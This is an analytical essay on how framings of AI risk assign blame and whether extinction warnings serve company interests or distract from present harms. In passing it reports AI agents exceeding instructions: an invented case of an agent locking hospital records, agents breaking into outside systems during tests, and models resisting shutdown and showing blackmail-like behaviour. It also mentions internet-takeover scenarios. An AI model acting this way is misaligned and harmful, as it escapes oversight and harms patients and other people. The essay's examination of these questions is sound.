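# Whose interests are served by which framing of AI risk

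## How can a description of AI risk shift responsibility?

AI risk covers the harms that artificial intelligence causes now or might cause later, from unfair loan refusals, voice-cloning fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. Researchers disagree on how to sort these harms and what to call them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects existing lists of risks, and by March 2026 its database held 1,725 risks from 74 sources. Authors sometimes used one word for several problems or several words for the same one. "Privacy", for example, could mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens.

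Word choice matters because a description of a harm usually implies who caused it. Critics of the AI industry say that companies prefer descriptions in which someone else is at fault, and people make the same complaint about investors, governments, funders and campaign groups. Communication scholars study such choices as "framing".

*Framing*, by the political communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), gives a widely used definition. To frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so as to promote a particular reading of it. A complete frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage during the cold war, in which reporters treated certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral charge and American support for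 the other side as the remedy.

What a description omits matters as much as what it emphasizes. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of those told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent of those told that 400 would die under the same programme. Entman adds two cautions that bear on AI. People often frame issues without realizing it, and a frame in a text may not influence readers, who bring their own beliefs.

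Five framings recur in arguments about AI. In the existential framing, the danger is human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. In the misuse framing, it is people who use a system for bad ends or against its rules. In the bias framing, it is automated decisions that treat groups of people unfairly, and in the labour framing, it is lost jobs, lower pay or worse working conditions. In the dismissive framing, which opposes the other four, people exaggerate the dangers of AI, and regulation would do more damage than the technology.

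The dismissive framing is also a frame, with its own problem and culprit. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts, one of them by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In Andreessen's manifesto, the problem is stagnation caused by regulators and sceptics, optimism is a moral duty, and the remedy is to build faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, instead asks for an international halt or strict limits on AI development. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wants power to move to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse a harmful system. Three texts are a small sample, and none of them represents the misuse framing, but their remedies are incompatible in places.

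### One attack, five descriptions

An invented case shows how blame shifts. A man with an ordinary account at an AI company tells an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using other software) to break into a billing firm and copy its customer list. The agent gets in and finds a connection to a hospital. Without being told to go further, it writes new attack code and uses it to lock the hospital's patient records. The hospital has recently dismissed half of its night-time computer staff, so nobody reads the alarm until morning. Meanwhile, the emergency department falls back on an automated tool that ranks patients by urgency. Without the records, the tool ranks patients who speak little English below others who are just as ill, and two of them suffer serious harm.

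A reporter could describe this as a loss of control, because an AI system exceeded its instructions and nobody stopped it. A prosecutor might call it misuse, because a criminal used a tool. A patients' group would start with the two people at the bottom of the list, and a trade union would start with the empty night shift. Someone who thinks the alarm over AI is overdone could answer that criminals were locking hospital records long before AI agents existed.

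| Telling | Who or what takes the blame | Remedy | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The agent, or the company that released it | Tests before release, limits on what companies may build | The man who ordered a break-in |
| Misuse | The man | Prosecution, identity checks, bans on accounts | The company's decision to sell so capable an agent |
| Unequal harm to patients | The maker of the ranking tool and the hospital that bought it | Audits of automated decisions, compensation | The attack |
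| Staff cuts | The hospital's managers | Minimum staffing, a say for workers in automation | The agent and its maker |
| Dismissive | Ordinary crime and weak security | Better backups, no new AI law | Whatever the agent made easier |

Each of the five accounts is based on accurate facts, so a description can shift responsibility a long way without anyone lying.

The table also shows that a framing does not by itself determine who is blamed. In the first row, blame can stop at the agent or extend to the company behind it. This choice already arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security tests. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling such agents "rogue". They argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect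 the setting that managers designed for it risk building the company's defence. The misuse framing leaves the same choice, since one can blame only the man or also ask why the agent obeyed him.

The political scientist Deborah Stone sorted the causes people give for public problems into four kinds, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarises. An accident is nobody's fault. An intentional cause is a person or group that knowingly did harm. An inadvertent cause is a well-meant policy with bad results. A mechanical cause is a thing without a will of its own that people designed, programmed or trained. The chapter's example of a mechanical cause is a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. Human error set off the alert, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the slow correction.

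An AI agent fits the mechanical kind well, and that description still includes the people who trained it. Calling the agent "rogue" instead presents the event as an accident or as an intentional harm committed by the software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the habit of describing AI in human terms, warns that organisations may overstate how independent a system is and so obscure the human decisions around it.

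In some cases, the agent's part really is hard to separate from the person's. Slattery and colleagues sorted risks by whether the source document named a human or an AI system as the cause, and 21 percent of the risks they coded fell into a remaining group, where the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction of the two. The hospital case would belong in that group. In *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman similarly writes that the law can cope with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions begin where delegation turns into loss of control. The man delegated the break-in at the billing firm, but a court would have to decide whether he also delegated what happened at the hospital.

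The word "responsible" is ambiguous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) splits it into who ought to act against a risk, who is able to, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. The man in the example contributed most directly. The AI company was probably best able to prevent the attack, and the hospital owed its patients care whoever the attacker was. Anyone who describes the case under a single heading gives one of these parts more weight than the others, usually without saying so.

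In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. The experts worked anonymously over three rounds, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. On a five-point scale of responsibility, they gave developers of general-purpose AI a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar scores. They rated users and the affected public, whom they judged most exposed to harm, as moderately responsible at most. These ratings are opinions, and a panel of experts can all overlook the same thing, but they offer a rough baseline. An account of the hospital case that never mentions the developer departs from what most of these experts would expect.

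No one has to choose a single framing. The same panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimates assumed that governments and companies took sensible precautions, and were 12 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11 percent for inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues also note that their categories for dangerous capabilities and deliberate attacks overlap, as loss of control and misuse do at the hospital. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls it a caricature to sort people into two camps, one worried about extinction and the other about present injustice, as public debate often does. It points out that both supposed camps distrust the companies' sense of responsibility and support many of the same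 policies.

A company can also combine framings. It could talk about extinction to a legislature and misuse in its terms of service, and tell investors that the fears are overblown. That alone would not show bad faith, because senators and customers ask different questions. It would be suspicious if the company contradicted itself, for example by telling a court that its agent is an ordinary tool and telling lawmakers that nobody may be able to control it.

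### Benefit, motive and effect

The charge that a framing "serves" somebody runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One question is whether the actor ends up better off under this description than under the available alternatives. Sales figures, liability rules, draft laws and funding records can help answer this, and the comparison has to be explicit. If the hospital case is classed as misuse, the AI company may escape a damages claim, but it may also have to pay for identity checks on every customer. Bristow and colleagues list several ways in which talk of extinction can benefit AI companies, whether or not it is true. Such talk makes their products sound powerful and their jobs important, encourages investment, draws attention away from disputes over copyright and surveillance, and may help large firms win rules that burden smaller rivals, a form of regulatory capture.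 News outlets also gain, since alarming stories attract readers.

Motive is a separate matter and much harder to establish. The useful evidence is internal, such as emails, minutes, sworn testimony, or a gap between what executives say in private and in public. Timing helps a little, because a person who held a view for years before it was profitable, or kept it when it was losing them money, probably did not adopt it for the money. People fairly often benefit from a description they didn't choose for that reason. Bristow and colleagues remark that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests by accident when they talk about extinction, and Entman's point that framing can be unconscious means that a company's staff could settle on a convenient description without planning to.

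The effect of a framing, meaning whether it changed what anybody believed or did, can differ from what its users intended. Experiments can measure whether a framing changes what readers worry about or whom they blame. In one, by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, stories about extinction made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Such experiments cannot show what happens inside a ministry or a foundation, so evidence of a framing's effect on policy has to come from the history of particular bills, budgets and court rulings.

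### Why a gain does not make a claim false

Even if all three charges hold and a company has successfully promoted a framing for profit, the framing could still be correct. Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the law. The owners have an obvious interest in that result, but the studies may still be sound.

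However, a belief's origin is sometimes relevant to whether it is true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, argues that the way a person came to a belief can support it if the method usually yields true beliefs, such as looking at a nearby object in good light. The case for rejecting a belief because of its origin is weaker. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but learning that someone believes something out of wishful thinking only removes a reason to trust that person. The method would count against the belief itself only if it were what Klement calls anti-reliable, wrong more often than right, and he thinks such methods are rare.

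An example with invented numbers shows how a company's interests affect the value of its warnings as evidence. A reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI agents can escape their operators' control, and a developer then announces that they can. If the announcement brings free publicity, and the developer would have made it with 80 percent probability whether or not it was true, the reader should stay at 50 percent. If the announcement reduces sales, and the developer would have made it with 80 percent probability if true but only 20 percent if false, the reader should move to 80 percent. In the first case, self-interest makes the announcement useless as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true. The reader therefore has reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word, such as test results that outsiders can repeat.

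It is fair to ask whose interests the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues serves. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it and reviewed its design. A bank is more likely to buy general-purpose AI than to sell it, so a finding that developers bear the most responsibility suits the funder. The researchers state that the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data, and they have made the data public. A sceptic can therefore check the ratings, which is better than dismissing the study.

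## Are extinction warnings a sales pitch?

Critics who call extinction warnings advertising argue that a technology that could end civilization must be extremely powerful, and power is what AI companies have to sell. As Serazio (2026) puts it in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, a program that can wipe out humanity can surely deal with some work email. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks the pitch has become more frenzied as the finances have become shakier, because investors are paying for a very expensive technology whose business model is still speculative. In his account, the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". Other critics go further and say that executives issue the warnings for that purpose.

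### From the 2023 statement to the 2026 share listings

The current form of the dispute dates from 2023. That March, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking for an immediate pause in the development of more powerful AI systems. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

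A *Nature* editorial objected in June that talk of AI destroying humanity suited the technology companies. The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made much the same complaint. They thought the industry was pointing regulators towards imaginary dangers and away from harms that its products already caused.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, has a Google vice president among its four authors. They consider extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely, partly because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They also argue that making it a global priority would use up attention and money needed to address present harms. This is the distraction hypothesis, which is separate from the advertising charge because a warning could sell software without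 distracting anyone.

By April 2026 the complaint had become a theory of corporate strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, points out that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter stopped developing AI. He offers no internal document as proof of a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the message worked than that they met in secret. He remarks that the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to worry about, always played its dangers down. That comparison is a problem for the advertising theory, because it suggests that fear is usually bad for business. AI might be an exception, because people who buy AI are paying for capability, while people who buy electricity don't care how powerful a reactor's fuel is.

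The theory gained new support in 2026, when warnings twice coincided with fundraising. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for an initial public offering (IPO) of its shares. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported that within two weeks both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for IPOs.

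In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a widely shared post in which he called for a pause and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". A colleague put the odds of extinction at more than 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for regulation and for independent tests before release.

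In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press asked experts, analysts and former government evaluators what the companies stood to gain. The companies appeared to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety checks, with midterm elections approaching and investors hoping to profit from the listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or warfare. She noted that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training its most advanced models.

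Shoker's view carries some weight because she worked inside OpenAI. But she describes who benefits from the conversation and doesn't report a meeting or message in which anyone chose the topic for that reason. The timing is weak evidence too. Anthropic had begun the listing process three months before Coxon resigned, so almost anything Amodei said that autumn would have come shortly before the sale. OpenAI fits the theory less well, because a company that hoped fear would raise its share price had little reason to put off selling shares. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reported that Altman called a stock market debut "ill-advised" in September, while Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion.

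### Are researchers outside the companies as worried?

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander responded in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) to accusations that the warnings hype the product, distract from nearer harms, and prepare the way for rules only a few large companies could satisfy. He calls all three accusations "clearly false". He argues that experts with no ties to the companies worry just as much, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

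Alexander's main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. He describes the respondents as mostly academics without company affiliations. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that it surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. Company researchers also publish there, so the survey mixes insiders with outsiders.

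The wording of the question also affects the result. Someone who expects humanity to survive but permanently lose control would be counted together with someone who expects extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 38 to 51 percent of researchers in the 2023 round gave a chance of at least 10 percent, depending on which version of the question they were asked. Alexander's "over half", from the 2024 round, is in line with the top of that range.

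A common suspicion is that worried people are more likely to answer surveys about AI risk. In 2023 AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that participants were paid so that people with little interest in the subject would answer too. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5 percent, the same as the whole group. This is a good answer to the suspicion that activists produced the result, though it can't show that anyone's guess is accurate. The organisers call the forecasts rough estimates, but news headlines turned the median into a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

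Another survey seems to contradict Alexander. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked people to write down the one thing that worried them most, rather than to give a probability. Only about 3 percent named existential risk, well behind malicious use, misinformation and jobs.

| | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | University College London survey, 2024 |
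|---|---|---|
| People contacted | Authors from six leading AI conferences and journals (18,459 working addresses) | 99,516 authors of AI papers in an online archive |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | Yes | None |
| Question | How likely is human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance | 3.4 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent alignment and control |

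Each team criticises the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the earlier surveys, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. AI Impacts replies that the O'Donovan survey had a response rate of only 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, but that figure matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed come to about 4.3 percent of the people contacted.

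The two results are compatible, because a researcher can see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. Comparing people inside and outside the companies is a more useful test of Alexander's argument. In AI Impacts' 2023 comparison, researchers in industry and academia both gave a median risk of at least 5 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. Working for a company doesn't seem to make researchers more alarmed, so Alexander is right that the worry isn't a corporate invention. The London survey does show a difference in emphasis, since chief executives warned the United Nations of a danger that few researchers put first.

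Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began campaigning about the danger in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion, and says he isn't worried. Alexander adds people who gave up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. These people are good evidence of sincerity, but Alexander picked them. He also wrongly writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, though by his own account Hinton left a job at Google to start campaigning.

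The agreement may also be less independent than it looks. Karpf (2026) observes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that has discussed dangerous AI for years. If critics and employees learned the same arguments in the same circles, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. It is harder to explain the views of survey respondents who had barely thought about the subject this way.

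### Does early sincerity rule out later commercial use?

Alexander's evidence on company leaders starts with Amodei. A 62-page record dated October 27, 2013 documents a strategy discussion between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky (a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and others concerned about dangerous AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, so it is hard to argue that he adopted the subject for commercial reasons.

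The second record is an interview with the podcast *80,000 Hours* in July 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI. He said that he worked mainly on safety, on a team of two with Paul Christiano. He was afraid that rival organisations would race to build powerful AI and neglect safety, and he hoped that they could learn to cooperate. The passages that Alexander quotes concern technical safety and competition, and they don't mention extinction. They are similar in spirit to the 2026 warnings but far from the "exact same warnings" that Alexander describes. In September 2026 Amodei was instead describing a takeover of the internet that might become possible within a year.

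Alexander's own material also shows that people in one company can have different motives. He quotes the *New Yorker*'s account of Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that might prevent an arms race. He recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one man's recollection, but such internal evidence bears on motive, and it distinguishes Amodei's motives from Brockman's. We can infer little from Amodei's record about why OpenAI, where Brockman's faction usually won, issues warnings today.

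Even for Amodei, the early record shows only where the belief came from. He has held it for thirteen years, but he still chooses when to repeat it, to whom and how loudly, and a company can build a brand on a belief its founders sincerely hold. Serazio likewise says that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. The State of AI, an industry publication, describes how this could work at Anthropic, where people who had left OpenAI used their willingness to name the danger to set their company apart. Anthropic's reputation for safety also helped with hiring, and was why Coxon joined earlier in 2026.

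Karpf, a frequent critic of the industry, agrees with Alexander that insiders mean what they say, but he concludes that their sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe them. That is a sound point about whether the warnings are true, but his agreement that insiders are sincere weakens the charge that the warnings are advertising. If even hostile observers accept that sincerity, all that remains of the charge is that insiders profit from saying what they believe.

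### Do the warnings raise sales or share prices?

Whether AI companies profit from extinction warnings depends on the audience. A business that buys software wants it to be both capable and obedient, so a supplier who says its product might escape control is describing a defect. An investor might take the same warning as a forecast of enormous revenue, or of enormous damages. In claiming that the plot would be foolish, Alexander assumes that the warnings do the companies more harm than good.

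One way round this difficulty is the Associated Press's suggestion that the companies used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders. On this account, a warning only has to persuade people who are already going to buy AI to choose the supplier most worried about it, even if it doesn't make anyone want AI. That strategy would make sense for Anthropic but would serve the industry poorly, and it would stop working if frightened customers or governments turned against AI altogether.

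Extinction warnings didn't stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17 percent higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic’s prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). But investors were already enthusiastic about the company before the September warnings. Its previous funding round had valued it at $965 billion. On September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, traders on the prediction market Polymarket saw about a 60 percent chance that it would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Later warnings can't have created that expectation, although Anthropic's earlier ones might have contributed to it.

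Anthropic's commitment to safety may even lower its share price. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally obliged to weigh the benefit of humanity against its shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock.

Sales figures are no clearer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this disappointing by the company's standards and attributes the slowdown to complaints about its models, a data retention problem and stronger competition from OpenAI. He doesn't list the warnings as either a help or a hindrance. Most of the quarter had also passed before Coxon resigned.

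Serazio calls AI a deeply unpopular technology and cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey. If the warnings were meant to make AI popular, more than three years of them have failed, though they might still have persuaded people that AI is powerful. None of these numbers separates the effect of the warnings from the effects of better models, television advertising or a rising market, so they can't show whether using warnings as a sales pitch would have been foolish. Even showing that the strategy would fail is only modest evidence that nobody tried it, because companies sometimes do foolish things.

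### What Anthropic told its investors

Share-offering documents are a better test because companies write them for investors, the people the supposed pitch should impress most. American law requires companies selling shares to the public to disclose the main risks to their business. Anthropic's disclosure, filed on October 26, 2026, was unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, a rival AI developer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives the word counts as 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta when it went public.

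The length of the risk factors section in Anthropic's S-1 is a poor measure of alarm, since many of its pages concern ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computers. The list also includes Amodei's personal reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). More unusually, Anthropic told investors that models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down, and that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

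Anthropic writes cautiously about extinction in the filing, attributing the worry to other people and attaching a condition. It says people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers fail to use appropriate safeguards. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz takes extinction very seriously and may be too quick to notice softening. Still, the filing is plainly milder than Amodei's public warning a few weeks earlier.

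This counts against the simple advertising theory. If talk of extinction sold shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to put it at the front of the document and state it in its own voice. On its cover page, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's commitment to AI safety, its duty to humanity and the trust that will choose a majority of its directors. That is closer to presenting Anthropic as a careful supplier than to presenting its product as dangerous. The best evidence for the advertising charge is in the founders' letter to prospective shareholders, where a single sentence covers both AI's power and its danger. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself", they write, adding that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good.

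Readers can't tell from the filing how worried Anthropic's management is. Companies risk lawsuits if they leave out a serious danger and lose little by including a remote one, so the company's lawyers would probably have wanted the warning whether the chance of catastrophe was large or tiny.

The contrast is more troubling for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. Mowshowitz reads it as the core of the business plan in the filing, where Anthropic argues that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The campaigner Max Tegmark accuses the company's leaders of warning in public that self-improving systems could cause extinction while boasting to prospective investors that the same work is their "competitive advantage". The two statements are compatible, since a technology can be both profitable and lethal, but the investors hear mostly about the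 profit. This is nearly the reverse of the original charge that companies use warnings of danger as a sales pitch.

### Warnings as evidence against the companies

The companies' opponents have also cited the warnings. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because its own builders admit it could threaten humanity. After the filing, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that such risks needed more scrutiny before they became entangled with public capital markets.

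The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, had long accused Anthropic of exploiting fear for political advantage. He now said that its IPO "must be paused" until someone investigated Coxon's claims. Sacks has his own interests here, since he opposes a slowdown in AI development and the theory that warnings are marketing gives a reason to ignore them. Trump, who has resisted new AI regulation, goes further and calls the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. The charge of self-interest is equally useful to people who want no rules and people who want different ones, and both groups need the same evidence to support it.

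A lawsuit against AI companies cites their leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, the trade publication Claims Journal reported. The suit is based on California's laws against unfair business practices and asks the court to block further development of the most advanced models.

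The suit makes Alexander's point about foolishness more plausible, since an executive who only wanted publicity would be creating evidence that the company knew of the danger. How much that evidence would hurt the company depends on whether the court accepts the argument. Anthropic has anticipated part of the problem, because the warning in its prospectus is conditional on safeguards failing, and a plaintiff would have to omit that condition to quote the warning as a confession.

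## Does talk of extinction draw concern or blame away from present harms?

Plaintiffs and senators quote extinction warnings against AI companies, so the warnings don't seem to protect the companies much. Critics reply that the warnings still benefit the companies by distracting people from harms that AI products already cause. *Nature*'s editors and others put forward this distraction hypothesis in 2023. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) states it more strongly, calling the extinction thesis an "ideological distraction" from corporate surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

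The hypothesis covers both concern and blame, which could change separately. After reading about extinction, a person might stay just as worried about unfair hiring software but start to blame the software instead of the company that made it.

### What the argument assumes

Critics have mostly stated the hypothesis in newspapers, blogs and interviews, without setting out the steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it from such sources as a formal argument with two premises. One is that talk of extinction has four effects:

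- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their bills on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The other premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute both premises. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. Executives also dominated policy discussions about tobacco and energy, usually while playing down the dangers, so AI executives' prominence probably comes from money and power. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.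 Even if all four effects were real, attention to one danger might spread to others.

Some of this is persuasive, but the evidence about companies is weak. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's decision in 2024 to take an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. That shows how a company reacts to a scandal, but it is little evidence of which risks the company prefers to discuss. The Newsom example is also out of date, because California passed a safety law for the most advanced models a year later. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he has a stake in the answer too. The paper concludes, fairly modestly, that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported".

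The reconstruction also leaves out a step, because none of the four effects is itself a loss to people harmed by AI today. A bill about future AI distracts from present harms only if legislators would otherwise have spent the time on those harms. The critics therefore need to show that attention is limited and that talk of extinction draws it away from present harms in particular. Swoboda and colleagues admit that there could be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, helps with present harms but may do nothing about extinction.

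Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" also assumes that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) disputes this in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and suggests that people should tolerate no higher risk from an AI that threatens the species. He accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason to work on near and distant dangers together. If he is right, some loss of attention to present harms could be justified, but his principle doesn't determine how much, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

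### What people worry about after reading of extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. All the participants were American except for 1,500 British people in the May study. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats. Another read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

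Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: how capable AI is of causing the outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 10 and capability from 1 to 5, with a 1 to 10 version of the capability scale added in June.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
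|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
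| Likelihood of immediate risks | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this, and researchers usually count a result as significant if its value is below 0.05.

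The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't reliably lower any rating of immediate risks, and in February they raised one. In June, participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and expected about the same impact from both. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate risks.

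The best evidence on the other side is the May result, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks. The fall narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it is plausible, because an unfair loan decision may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the larger June study, with 4,800 people, found a slight rise that could easily be chance. The June ratings are also probably less noisy, because participants rated every statement in each category, whereas those in May rated one picked at random. The June study had no British participants, so it can't show whether the fall was real among them.

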